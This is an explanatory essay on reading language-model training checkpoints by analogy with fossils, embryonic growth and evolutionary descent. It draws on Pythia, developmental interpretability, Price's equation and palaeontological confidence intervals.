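# Reading Model Checkpoints by Analogy with Fossils, Growth and Evolutionary Descent

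## Checkpoints, fossils, growth and descent

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire most of their behaviour in training, an automated process of adjustment that can last for months. Researchers have two kinds of material for studying how a particular behaviour arose. The first is checkpoints, copies of a model that developers save while it trains, which show the same model at many stages of training. The second is the large stock of finished models, many of which developers made by training an earlier model further.

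Biologists have long worked with material that resembles model checkpoints, such as fossils, embryos and family trees of species, and they have methods for drawing conclusions from each. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argues in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that her field should follow the example of evolutionary biology. How far the comparison goes is open to dispute, starting with whether a training run is more like growth or evolution.

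### How training makes a model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that predicts what comes next in a text. The prediction depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced 16 models for research on training, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They make a convenient example because their data, code and checkpoints are all public.

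Before training starts, a random-number generator sets the parameters, and the model's predictions are worthless. Training then proceeds in steps. At each step the model receives a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A formula called the loss measures how poor those predictions were. For language models it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next:

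$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ tokens and $x_{<i}$ for the text before it. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a loss of about 10.8, which is roughly the loss of an untrained model.

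The computer next calculates the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter went up a little. Every parameter then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of training according to a schedule. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, "descent" because the loss goes down and "stochastic" because each batch is only a sample of the data. Most developers use a refinement of it, such as Adam, which was used to train Pythia. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares to steady each update.

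Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one training step covers about 2.1 million tokens. After 143,000 steps, each model had trained on about 300 billion tokens.

A training run is one continuous optimisation of this kind, from random parameters to the last step. Its seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting parameters and often the order of the data. With a different seed, the same recipe gives a somewhat different model. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine runs for each of several Pythia sizes, making fifty with the originals, and released about 7,000 more checkpoints. Such repeat runs are rare for large models. Saphra considers this a serious gap, because small accidents early in training can push a model in a direction from which it never recovers.

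Everything so far describes pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large and general body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text well but is not very useful as an assistant. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more selective dataset. The original model is the parent of the fine-tuned one. The most common kinds of fine-tuning are supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers), preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (learning from a score). Developers often apply several in a row and call the sequence post-training.

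The chains of parents and children can cross from one developer to another. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists one that starts with Mistral-7B, from the company Mistral, passes through a supervised fine-tune and ends at Zephyr, a chat model published by Hugging Face. A base model and the models derived from it form a model family, though the term also covers a developer's series of separately trained models that share data and methods, such as Pythia.

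*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an unusually complete family of the first sort. The Allen Institute for AI pre-trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, and finally trained them for a shorter stage on long documents. Three lines of models descend from the base. Think models write out their reasoning, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. The institute counts midtraining as part of making the base model and fine-tuning as the start of a new one. Both stages update the weights with much the same arithmetic, so the line between growth and descent is partly a matter of convention.

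Models can also descend from one another in ways that most animals cannot. Merging makes one model by combining the parameters of two or more trained models, often by averaging them. The Olmo 3 team, for example, midtrained its 32-billion-parameter model in two parallel runs and then merged them. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so behaviour can pass between models that have no parameters in common.

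### What a checkpoint holds, and why developers save one

At its simplest, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one step of training. Anyone who has it can run and test the model as it was at that step. Resuming training exactly requires more. Developers also save the optimiser's state, which under Adam means two running averages for every parameter (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *GoCkpt*), so a checkpoint of a model with 12 billion parameters holds about 36 billion numbers. Exact resumption also requires the state of the random-number generators, which *DataStates-LLM* (2026) lists among a checkpoint's contents, and the position reached in the data, which *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) says is needed to restore a failed training process.

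These extras let researchers do a branch run, which starts from a saved checkpoint of an earlier run with something changed. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7 or 21 per cent of some Pythia runs with most pronouns switched to feminine forms, and the models scored better on a test of gender bias.

Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta's training run for its 175-billion-parameter OPT model took 33 days on 992 processors and restarted more than 105 times. The longest stretch without a fault was 2.8 days. Training can also go wrong while the hardware is working, when the loss stalls or jumps. Engineers then go back to the last good checkpoint and skip the data that caused the problem or change a setting.

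How often to save is a question with a neat answer. Suppose a save costs $T$ seconds of lost work, faults arrive at a rate of $p$ per second, and the developer saves every $\tau$ seconds. Saving wastes a fraction $T/\tau$ of the time. Each fault destroys on average half an interval of work, which wastes a further $p\tau/2$. The sum is smallest when

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{2T/p}$$

Zhang and colleagues report that training of Meta's Llama 3 was interrupted every three hours on average. Assuming each save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be about 19 minutes. This calculation doesn't depend on when the model learns anything. Pythia's developers instead designed their schedule with research in mind. They saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model.

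A checkpoint from the middle of a long run can perform worse than a model whose full training run used the same amount of text. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained to completion on 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on both general tasks and mathematical reasoning. The learning rate is a likely reason, since the checkpoints had not yet had the small updates that settle a model at the end of its run.

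### The terms from biology

The fossil record is the preserved remains of past organisms. *New Protocetid Whale from the Middle Eocene of Pakistan* compares two early whales, *Maiacetus*, which lived 47.5 million years ago and had well-formed hind legs and feet, and *Dorudon*, which lived 36.5 million years ago and was fully aquatic. Palaeontologists use such series to work out the order in which traits appeared. One such question, from *Relationships of Cetacea (Artiodactyla) Among Mammals*, is whether whales acquired ears for underwater hearing while they could still move easily on land. The record has large, uneven gaps. According to a University of Maryland text, fossilisation is rare and favours animals with skeletons over soft-bodied ones.

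Ontogeny is the development of one individual over its life. Living baleen whales, which filter their food from the water, briefly grow teeth in the womb and resorb them before birth, as *Morphological variation of the relictual alveolar structures in the mandibles* describes. Their fossil relatives had teeth as adults. Facts like this once made recapitulation appealing, the claim that an individual's development repeats the evolutionary history of its ancestors. Biologists had given up the strict form of that claim by the middle of the twentieth century.

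Phylogeny is the branching history of descent that connects species. DNA comparisons identify hippopotamuses as the closest living relatives of whales, and *Phylogenomic Resolution of the Cetacean Tree of Life Using Target Sequence Capture* dates their last common ancestor to about 54 million years ago.

Homology is a resemblance between species that inherited a trait from a common ancestor. The American Museum of Natural History's *Hands Or Wings, Flippers Or Paws?* illustrates it with the bones in a whale's flipper, a bat's wing and a human arm. Biologists call a resemblance that arose separately convergence. *Postcranial anatomy of the Miocene hippopotamoids of Toros‐Menalla, Chad* reports the prevailing view that dependence on water most probably evolved separately in whales and hippos, even though they are each other's closest living relatives.

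*Bringing Homologies Into Focus* (Thanukos, 2008) warns that a claim of homology means little unless it specifies which lineages and which aspect of the trait it compares, and this applies to AI models too. For example, llamas and guinea pigs both have a protein called zeta-crystallin in the lenses of their eyes. They inherited it from a common ancestor, in which it probably did a chemical job elsewhere in the body, and each lineage seems to have started using it in the lens independently. The protein is therefore homologous, but its use in the lens is convergent.

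The comparative method tests an explanation by comparing many lineages while allowing for their shared ancestry. Biologists have long suspected that males evolve larger testes where they compete more to father offspring. Soulsbury (2010), in *Genetic Patterns of Paternity and Testes Size in Mammals*, tested this with genetic data on paternity. Testes size correlated with how often a litter had several fathers and with the share of offspring that the dominant male fathered, but not with how many young were fathered by males from outside the group. The statistical models corrected for the species' family tree. Without that correction, ten closely related species that all inherited large testes from one ancestor would count as ten pieces of evidence, when they are closer to one. Linguists now apply the same technique to languages, but *Computational Typology* (2025) reports that their trees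 stop at the edge of a language family, because nobody can demonstrate a common ancestor beyond it.

### Two situations

Checkpoints from a single training run can be used to study when and how a behaviour arose. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) examined 22 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. It tracked attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, and looked for a pattern that the model's scheme for marking word order leaves in their parameters. During the first half-billion tokens, the heads looked no different from chance. The pattern formed sharply between 1 and 4 billion tokens, then changed slowly until training ended at 300 billion. Both models showed the same history. The sharp change was over within the first 1.5 per cent of training, and the final model alone could not have revealed this timing. The researchers also tried to identify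 early in training which head would come to specialise in the immediately preceding token, but could not.

Other studies of this kind differ in how many checkpoints they use. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models handle words with several meanings, uses all 154 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, while *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints per model to compare the order in which abilities emerge across several model families. Researchers call the wider programme developmental interpretability. Its central claim, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that many properties that are hard to analyse in a fixed checkpoint become clearer through the process that produced them.

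Someone with many finished models can ask what a training choice tends to produce. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six base models from four developers with their post-trained versions to learn how post-training affects the way models use the information they hold. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports correlations across 21 base models, but five of those are sizes of a single series, BLOOM, and five more are sizes of another, OPT. If the BLOOM models behave alike because they share data and methods, a correlation across all 21 may count the same fact several times.

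The two situations can also be confused. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Saphra describes how her colleagues fine-tuned text classifiers from many seeds and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, some of which did better on unfamiliar data. She worried that one cluster might just be an earlier stage of the other, in which case the only finding would be that some runs were slow. Checkpoints ruled this out, because models at the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some others crossed over to the better one. She also grants that observation has limits and that causal claims need interventions.

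The ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated the same two questions for animal behaviour in 1963. He asked how a behaviour develops in an individual's lifetime and, separately, through what historical stages it evolved. He also asked about its mechanism and its function. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies his scheme to AI, but uses "evolution" to mean the incentives that shaped the dominant models, which is broader than descent from parent to child.

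The table below pairs each kind of material with the biological idea that seems closest to it. The pairings are a proposal, and any of them could fail. Comparing a training run to growth is of little use if runs with different seeds share no stages. A family tree assumes that each model has one parent, but merged models have more than one.

| Material held | Nearest biological counterpart | Question the counterpart is used to answer |
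|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run, in order | Ontogeny | When did the behaviour appear, and what came before it? |
| The same checkpoints, with the steps between them lost | Fossil record | What order of events can an incomplete record support? |
| Finished models linked by fine-tuning, merging or distillation | Phylogeny | Which model descends from which, and did two models inherit a behaviour they share? |
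| Finished models that differ in a training choice | Comparative method | Does the choice tend to produce the behaviour, once shared ancestry is allowed for? |

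## Deciding whether a training run resembles growth or evolution

The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Saphra adapted his sentence, telling Quanta Magazine that nothing in AI makes sense "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", which puts the training run in the place of evolution. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, instead compare a training run to the development of one individual, and use "evolution" for how the field's algorithms change over the years. Other writers compare pre-training to the evolution of a species and the model's later use to the life of one animal.

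Whether a training run is more like growth or evolution affects which methods a researcher can borrow. Population geneticists track how common each variant is from one generation to the next, so their methods don't work on a single individual. Embryologists describe stages that nearly every member of a species passes through, which helps only if training runs share stages too.

### Saphra's evolutionary view

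Saphra begins her essay for The Gradient with small birds feeding cuckoo chicks, which Europeans for centuries took for an act of Christian hospitality. Watching the birds does little to refute this belief, because the host looks deceived only to someone who considers how the cuckoo's way of life evolved. Saphra thinks researchers who examine only finished models run a similar risk of finding an orderly structure inside the network and making up a purpose for it.

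Evolutionary biology suggests other explanations for such a structure. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have lost a function it had earlier in training. Some later ability may have depended on it, as complex eyes depended on simple light sensing. Or it may be a side effect that never had a function. Saphra gave Quanta Magazine the example of image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but networks perform better when researchers prevent them from forming during training.

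Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* also borrows biologists' standards of evidence. The prinia is an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each individual. The better explanation for these markings is that they help a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. European scientists first took the markings for camouflage. Species that such parasites favour have more distinctive eggs than other birds. Egg patterns are more elaborate in Africa and Australia, where nesting birds have lived with parasites for longer than in Europe. When a host species spreads to an island without parasites, its egg markings disappear over generations.

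Saphra and her colleagues looked for similar kinds of evidence in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object. Across 25 finished models trained from different seeds, the strength of this specialisation did not correlate significantly with grammatical ability. The connection was clearer in the training histories of three new runs, where the specialisation appeared abruptly at about step 20,000 and grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. Both changes came earlier when the researchers altered training to promote the specialisation, and grammatical ability stayed poor throughout when they suppressed it.

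This is good evidence that the grammatical ability depended on the specialised heads. It also includes the kind of intervention that Saphra asks for in The Gradient. Her example there is antibiotic resistance, which researchers study by deliberately exposing bacteria to the drug, because waiting for a natural experiment might take for ever. It is much weaker evidence that training resembles evolution. Saphra treats each continent in the prinia story like a checkpoint, but a population of birds changed on the continents over many generations, whereas BERT is a single network that changed during training. A feature that a network relied on at step 20,000 and no longer needs is more like a navel, which is left over from an individual's own growth, than a tailbone, which is left over from our ancestors' bodies.

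Her clusters of text classifiers also raise the question of whether one cluster is merely a younger stage of the other. The loss can be pictured as a landscape with a height for every possible setting of the parameters. A classifier's connections to other models on this landscape predicted how it would handle unfamiliar data, and the researchers suspected that separate runs had become trapped in separate basins. They used checkpoints to settle the question of growth. Palaeontologists have had a similar dispute about *Torosaurus*, a horned dinosaur that some of them take for a fully grown *Triceratops*. They also rely on evidence about growth, such as the maturity of the bone.

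Saphra acknowledges in the same essay that stochastic gradient descent "is not literally biological evolution". Her main argument would still hold if training resembled an individual's growth instead, because it requires only that a model's history matters.

### Training as development

Kaznatcheev and Kording treat the written description of an algorithm, the text or pseudocode that one scientist would give another, as the genotype, an organism's inherited information. They count every later step as development, including writing the program, compiling it and training the model. The trained model's behaviour corresponds to the phenotype, the traits that result.

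Evolution then happens in the population of published algorithms. Each year's papers at a conference such as NeurIPS differ from one another, take many traits from earlier papers, and influence later ones unequally. One such trait is the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. Over the years, ReLU has become common while tanh, an older rule, has become rarer.

Their account also explains why new ideas became easier to try. In 2002 Kording had to write one piece of code to calculate the loss and another to calculate its gradient, and any mismatch between the two was likely to ruin the model. In 2022 Kaznatcheev wrote only the code for the loss, because software now derives the gradient. Similarly, an animal's blood vessels grow in response to signals from tissue that lacks oxygen, so a mutation that enlarges an organ does not need a matching mutation to supply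 it with blood. Kaznatcheev and Kording admit that their account is qualitative. They don't know what the "genes" of an algorithm are, and they allow that scientists might be a better unit than papers, since many scientists write similar papers throughout their careers.

Tinbergen's four questions about animal behaviour make nearly the same distinction. For BERT's grammatical heads, mechanism is how the heads affect the model's output, and function is what they contribute to predicting words. Development is when and how they formed during a run, and evolution is where BERT's design came from and why researchers kept using it. *Machine behaviour* (2019), by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, applies this scheme to machines, treating a system's training as development and the reuse of its design in later systems as evolution. The distinction matters in practice because a chatbot's habit might come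 from its own fine-tuning data or from its parent's parameters, and the two cases require different evidence.

### Pre-training in the place of evolution

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from how little many animals need to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. He attributes such abilities to rules in the genome for wiring the brain. The genome has no room for the wiring itself. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with more than $10^3$ connections each, and naming the target of one connection takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. A full list would need

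$$10^{14} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

The genome's $3 \times 10^9$ nucleotides can hold two bits each, or about $6 \times 10^9$ bits in total. That is too little by a factor of roughly 600,000.

Zador describes animals as the product of two nested loops. Evolution changes the wiring rules over generations, and each animal learns during its own life. An artificial network that starts from random parameters has no evolved wiring, so its training has to do the work of both evolution and learning. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate, or inaccurate, a name for this training as "supervised learning".

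Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that natural selection and network training both fit a system to its surroundings through many small adjustments, without understanding the rules behind those surroundings. They trained a small network on 10,000 points from a sine curve between −5 and 5. It predicted new points accurately within that range but failed outside it, which they compare to an organism that may die outside its habitat.

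They also pair features of evolution with features of learning, and two of the pairs are weak. One matches the over-production of varied organisms with the dense sampling of varied experience, but the organisms are rival solutions, whereas the experiences are examples that a single solution has to fit. The other matches inheritance, which works across generations, with the adjustment of connections within one lifetime. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* also describes how animals come to see as blind fitting, in this case to what the newborn encounters. If growth and natural selection are both blind fitting, then showing that training is blind fitting doesn't tell us which one it resembles.

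Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, holds a more practical version of the view. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Patel, he calls pre-training "crappy evolution", meaning a feasible way to reach a starting point with a lot of built-in knowledge and ability, from which reinforcement learning can continue. He also says that developers are not training by evolution, since they train models to imitate text that people have put on the internet.

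Patel objected that evolution gives an animal a way to acquire knowledge, while pre-training gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy thought this was a fair objection, and distinguished the facts a model picks up in pre-training from the internal procedures it forms, including those behind in-context learning. In-context learning is the model's ability to learn a task from the text it is given while its parameters stay the same. Patel proposed that it corresponds to what an animal learns in its lifetime. Karpathy didn't fully agree, because in-context learning may itself involve something like a small gradient descent inside the network.

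Patel then estimated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 retains about 0.07 bits for each token of its pre-training text, but in use stores about 320 kilobytes for each token it is given, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy explained the difference by comparing the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in use to working memory. Earlier in the same conversation, pre-training had been compared to evolution, but here it was compared to reading within one person's life, so it would be unwise to rely much on either label.

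In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope objects to any argument from evolution to AI training. He is responding to people who expect AI systems to improve very suddenly at some point, because slow evolution produced human minds whose achievements then far outran it. Pope attributes the human jump to a peculiarity of evolution. Each animal learns throughout its life, but it passes on only its genes, and its learning is lost when it dies. At two updates per second for 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation. Culture let people pass some of that learning to their successors. Even if only one part in 10,000 got through, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

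Developers tune the settings on smaller models, then put most of their computing into one large run, which keeps what it has learned. The evolutionary process that produced the jump instead ran millions of learners for billions of steps each and deleted them all before making one small change to the recipe. Pope quotes OpenAI's report that it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. He considers learning within a lifetime a much more informative comparison than evolution.

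Pope and Zador largely agree about the facts. Neither sees the two loops that shaped animals, evolution and learning, in ordinary training. Zador concludes that training must achieve what the two loops achieve together, and Pope concludes that forecasts based on them do not apply. Both can be right, since Zador is describing the result of training and Pope is describing the process. Checkpoints record the process, so Pope's point matters more for reading them, although he made it about forecasting.

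### The conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out general conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population must vary. The variants must differ in how many offspring they leave. Offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause those differences.

An ordinary training run has one set of parameters at a time, and each step overwrites the previous set, so no sets compete and none leaves offspring. The run comes closest to meeting the condition of heredity, because the parameters at step 1,001 are nearly the same as those at step 1,000. But this similarity is like that between a child on Monday and the same child on Tuesday, which is not inheritance.

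An equation that George Price published in the same year makes the test exact:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z_i$ is a trait of individual $i$, such as a model's score on a test, $w_i$ is the number of its offspring, and $\Delta z_i$ is the average difference between those offspring and their parent. A bar and E both mark averages over the population. The first term, the covariance, is the change due to selection, and it is positive when individuals with high scores leave more offspring. The second is the change between parent and offspring. In an ordinary run, the population is one model and its only "offspring" is the same model a step later. The covariance is then zero, so all of the improvement, however large, is in the second term.

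Some ways of training a network meet the conditions for evolution. In *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process*, researchers trained a network by random mutation. They made one variant by adding a random amount to every connection and another by subtracting the same amounts. Then they ran all three networks on a stretch of 100 symbols, kept the one with the smallest error, and repeated the procedure from there if the error was still too high. The three networks competed in each round, and the winner passed its connections on. Gradient descent has no such competition, because the gradient already gives the direction in which to move each parameter.

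Someone who favours the evolutionary view can reply that selection acts inside the model, on its many features. These are internal patterns that respond to something such as a word or a grammatical role. Training strengthens some features and lets others fade, and researchers can track them as they appear and disappear across checkpoints. Lewontin's conditions can also apply to things other than whole organisms. According to *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, a Darwinian process needs only replicating units, hereditary variation and selection, whatever material it runs in. The mammalian immune system is one example, and the paper belongs to a research programme that explores whether populations of neurons could be another.

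An ordinary training run lacks replication. A feature that lasts from one checkpoint to the next is the same feature with slightly different parameters, and it hasn't produced copies that vary and compete. Unequal survival without reproduction is common in the non-living world. A river wears away soft pebbles faster than hard ones, for example, so the share of hard pebbles rises although no pebble reproduces. The case for evolution would succeed if someone showed that training copies features from one group of neurons to another, that the copies keep the peculiarities of the original, and that some copies then spread more than others. Without such a finding, "selection" of features is a reasonable metaphor for unequal survival, but the equations of inheritance don't apply.

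### How well growth fits

A training run resembles growth rather than evolution in two ways. The same model persists from start to finish, and its changes happen in order, with later ones sometimes depending on earlier ones, as grammatical ability in BERT depended on its specialised attention heads.

An animal, however, inherits a developmental programme, and it is hard to say what a network's programme would be. Hasson and colleagues compare a network's architecture to a genome, and Kaznatcheev and Kording give that role to the whole written recipe. This recipe mostly fixes how the model learns, while which abilities form, and in what order, depends heavily on the data.

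Researchers have built artificial networks with something closer to a genome. *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* describes systems in which an evolutionary algorithm modifies a set of developmental rules, and repeated use of those rules produces regular patterns of connection. Most of these networks could not change during their "lifetime", so they had evolution and growth without learning, which is nearly the reverse of a language model.

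A training run also has no adult form. The Pythia models of every size stopped at the same step, which their developers had fixed in advance. Part of what makes a finished model look mature comes from the learning-rate schedule, which would explain the gap that *EvoLM* found between completed runs and checkpoints of a longer one. A model trained on a given amount of text can be "adult" or "juvenile" depending on when its developer planned to stop. Describing a checkpoint as a percentage of the way to maturity is therefore risky, and it is safer to give its steps or tokens together with its learning rate.

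Experiments are needed to find out whether runs share stages. BERT's specialised heads appeared suddenly in all three of the new runs. *Interpretability through two lenses* cites studies in which networks with different architectures followed similar paths through training. But the text classifiers began from the same model and ended in different clusters. The table compares an ordinary run with each process.

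| Feature | One training run | Growth of an animal | Evolution by natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One set of parameters | One body | The make-up of a population |
| Starting point | Random parameters, already at full number | A fertilised egg with an inherited genome | An existing population |
| Source of change | A gradient calculated from each batch of data | Inherited programme and environment | Unequal reproduction of variants that differ by inheritance |
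| Competing variants | None | None needed | Required |
| Reproduction | None during the run | Not part of growth itself | Required |
| Order of stages | Some stages recur across seeds, others may not | Much the same across a species | No fixed order |
| End point | Set by budget and schedule | An adult form | None |
| Return to an earlier state | Possible from any full checkpoint | Impossible for the whole animal | Impossible in nature |

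In the last row, researchers have an advantage over embryologists because they can restart a single individual from the same moment as often as they like.

### Where selection among models does occur

Before a large run, developers usually try out many hyperparameters, which are settings they choose, such as the learning rate. The trials vary and the developers discard most of them, which satisfies two of Lewontin's conditions. The third, heredity, depends on how they search. If they draw each trial's settings at random, no trial inherits from another. If each new trial slightly changes the best earlier settings, the settings evolve, even though each trial trains its parameters from scratch.

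Kaznatcheev and Kording count automatic hyperparameter search as development. Once a published recipe includes the search, it runs again whenever someone follows the recipe, just as each embryo works out the layout of its blood vessels anew. The search can also be called selection without contradicting them, because they treat a published algorithm as the individual, while the selection description treats each trial as an individual.

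Selection can also work on the trained parameters. Suppose that a developer has four runs that score 50, 52, 54 and 60 on some test, with an average of 54. The developer drops the first three and starts four new runs from copies of the best, each of which gains 3 points with further training. The offspring numbers are 0, 0, 0 and 4, with an average of 1, so Price's first term is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i) = \frac{4 \times 60}{4} - 1 \times 54 = 6$$

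The second term is 3, so the new average is 54 + 6 + 3 = 63. Selection accounts for 6 of the 9 points and further training for the other 3. Population-based training, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, automates a procedure of this kind. Several runs train in parallel, and the weaker ones periodically copy the parameters of the stronger ones and continue with altered settings.

Ordinary practice includes less formal kinds of selection. Engineers who return to the last good checkpoint after the loss jumps, and then change a setting, are choosing between two continuations of one parent. A developer who trains several models and releases the best one also selects, but only once, and the effect accumulates only if new models descend from the winner. In both cases, outsiders mostly see the survivors. Kaznatcheev and Kording similarly suggest that a conference's rejected papers might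 be more informative than its accepted ones, because selection works by elimination.

The conditions for evolution hold most fully among published models. Developers choose some models as parents far more often than others, and a fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's parameters, so it inherits what the parent learned, including any mistakes. Zador points out that animals pass on only what can be encoded in the genome, whereas someone who reuses a network for a new task typically starts from all or most of its connections. A merged model inherits a mixture from several parents, which population genetics has methods for studying.

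## Checking what the saved record leaves out

Anyone who studies a training run as a kind of growth needs a good series of stages, as an embryologist does. A public set of checkpoints omits nearly all of the run, but the checkpoints it includes come in a known order, each has an exact date in training steps, and nothing in them has decayed. Palaeontologists have none of these advantages, so they have developed ways to estimate what is missing from their record. Checkpoints make only some of those estimates unnecessary.

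### How fossils and checkpoints differ

A fossil usually preserves only hard parts such as shell or bone. In *Forty years later*, a review of mass extinctions, Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill (2023) report that most palaeontologists distrust the division of fossils into species because so much of the living animal is missing, so they count genera (groups of related species) instead. A checkpoint, however, contains every parameter, so researchers can run any test on the model, including tests nobody had thought of when it was trained.

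Fossils are also hard to date. Early statistical studies of extinction sorted marine fossils into intervals that averaged 7.4 million years. The median species lasts only about 2 million years, so roughly 90 per cent of the species alive at the start of an interval would be gone by its end. A newer method uses a computer search to put the first and last appearances of species into a single sequence. According to Marshall and colleagues, its largest application so far covered 11,268 species from 3,112 measured rock sections in China and could separate events about 26,000 years apart. Checkpoints are easier to place in order because the developer labels each file with its step number.

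The most important difference is that absence is stronger evidence in a checkpoint than in a rock layer. If a model fails a reliable test for an ability at some checkpoint, it lacked that ability at that step, at least in the sense that the test measures. A rock layer without a certain shell doesn't show that the animal had died out, because the animal may have lived there without leaving a fossil, or the collector may have missed it.

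Developers sometimes publish a checkpoint's parameters in a coarser number format than they used in training. The rounded model behaves almost identically, but nobody can resume the training run exactly from it.

### Estimating the missing end of a fossil range

The last known fossil of a species is nearly always older than its extinction. In 1982 the palaeontologists Signor and Lipps showed that this can make a sudden mass extinction look gradual. Common species leave fossils almost up to the event, while the last known fossils of rare species are much older, so the species seem to die out one after another. Palaeontologists now call this the Signor–Lipps effect.

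Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates*, worked out how far the true end of a range might lie beyond the last find, assuming that finds are scattered at random between the true beginning and the true end. Gingerich and Uhen, in *Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges*, derived the same result more simply and used it to estimate when whales originated.

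Suppose that the true range has length $R$, that the observed range has length $O$, and that palaeontologists have found the species in $H$ separate layers, called fossil horizons. One find fixes the end of the range that is not in question. Each of the other $H-1$ finds had a chance of $O/R$ of falling within the observed range, so the chance that all of them did is $(O/R)^{H-1}$. If $R$ is very large compared with $O$, this chance is tiny. The longest range that is still plausible at a confidence level $C$ is the one for which the chance equals $1-C$. The possible extension, as a fraction $r$ of the observed range, is therefore

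$$r = \frac{R}{O} - 1 = (1-C)^{-1/(H-1)} - 1$$

With finds at 10 horizons and 95 per cent confidence, $r = 0.05^{-1/9} - 1 = 0.395$. If the finds span 10 metres of rock, the species' range may extend up to 3.95 metres above the highest find. The extension is 19 times the observed range with only two finds, and 3 per cent of it with 100. Strauss and Sadler applied the method to ammonites, extinct relatives of squid, from Seymour Island in Antarctica. An earlier study had recorded the highest find of each species in measured sections, and when Sadler mapped the rocks between those sections he found ammonites above the recorded limits.

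The weak point is the assumption that finds are random. Nawrot, Scarponi and colleagues tested it in *Stratigraphic signatures of mass extinctions* (2018), using 119 mollusc species that still live in the Adriatic. They drilled four cores through the sediments of Italy's Po plain and imagined that a catastrophe had killed every species today. A perfect record would show all 119 species up to the top of the cores, but only six reached it. The last finds bunched together at certain depths and looked like several separate extinctions, instead of thinning out gradually as the Signor–Lipps effect predicts.

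The cause was the sediment. Species that prefer deeper water vanished from the cores when the sea there became shallower, and layers rich in shells contained rare species that other layers lacked. Depending on the core, the 95 per cent interval of Strauss and Sadler fell short of the top for between 44 and 79 per cent of the species. A version that allowed for changes in the environment did better, failing for between 0 and 52 per cent. The reliability of confidence intervals for fossils therefore depends on how well we can account for how the fossils came to be there.

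### Dating an event between two checkpoints

If a model lacks an ability at step 5,000 and has it at step 6,000, it must have gained the ability between those steps. This conclusion needs no confidence level or assumption about random sampling, because the absence at step 5,000 is a fact about the model. Strauss and Sadler needed their formula only because palaeontologists can't be sure of an absence.

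If the test is noisy, for example because it has few questions, a model can seem to gain an ability that it already had. The model may also have gained and lost the ability between two earlier checkpoints, in which case the bracket contains a real change but not the first appearance.

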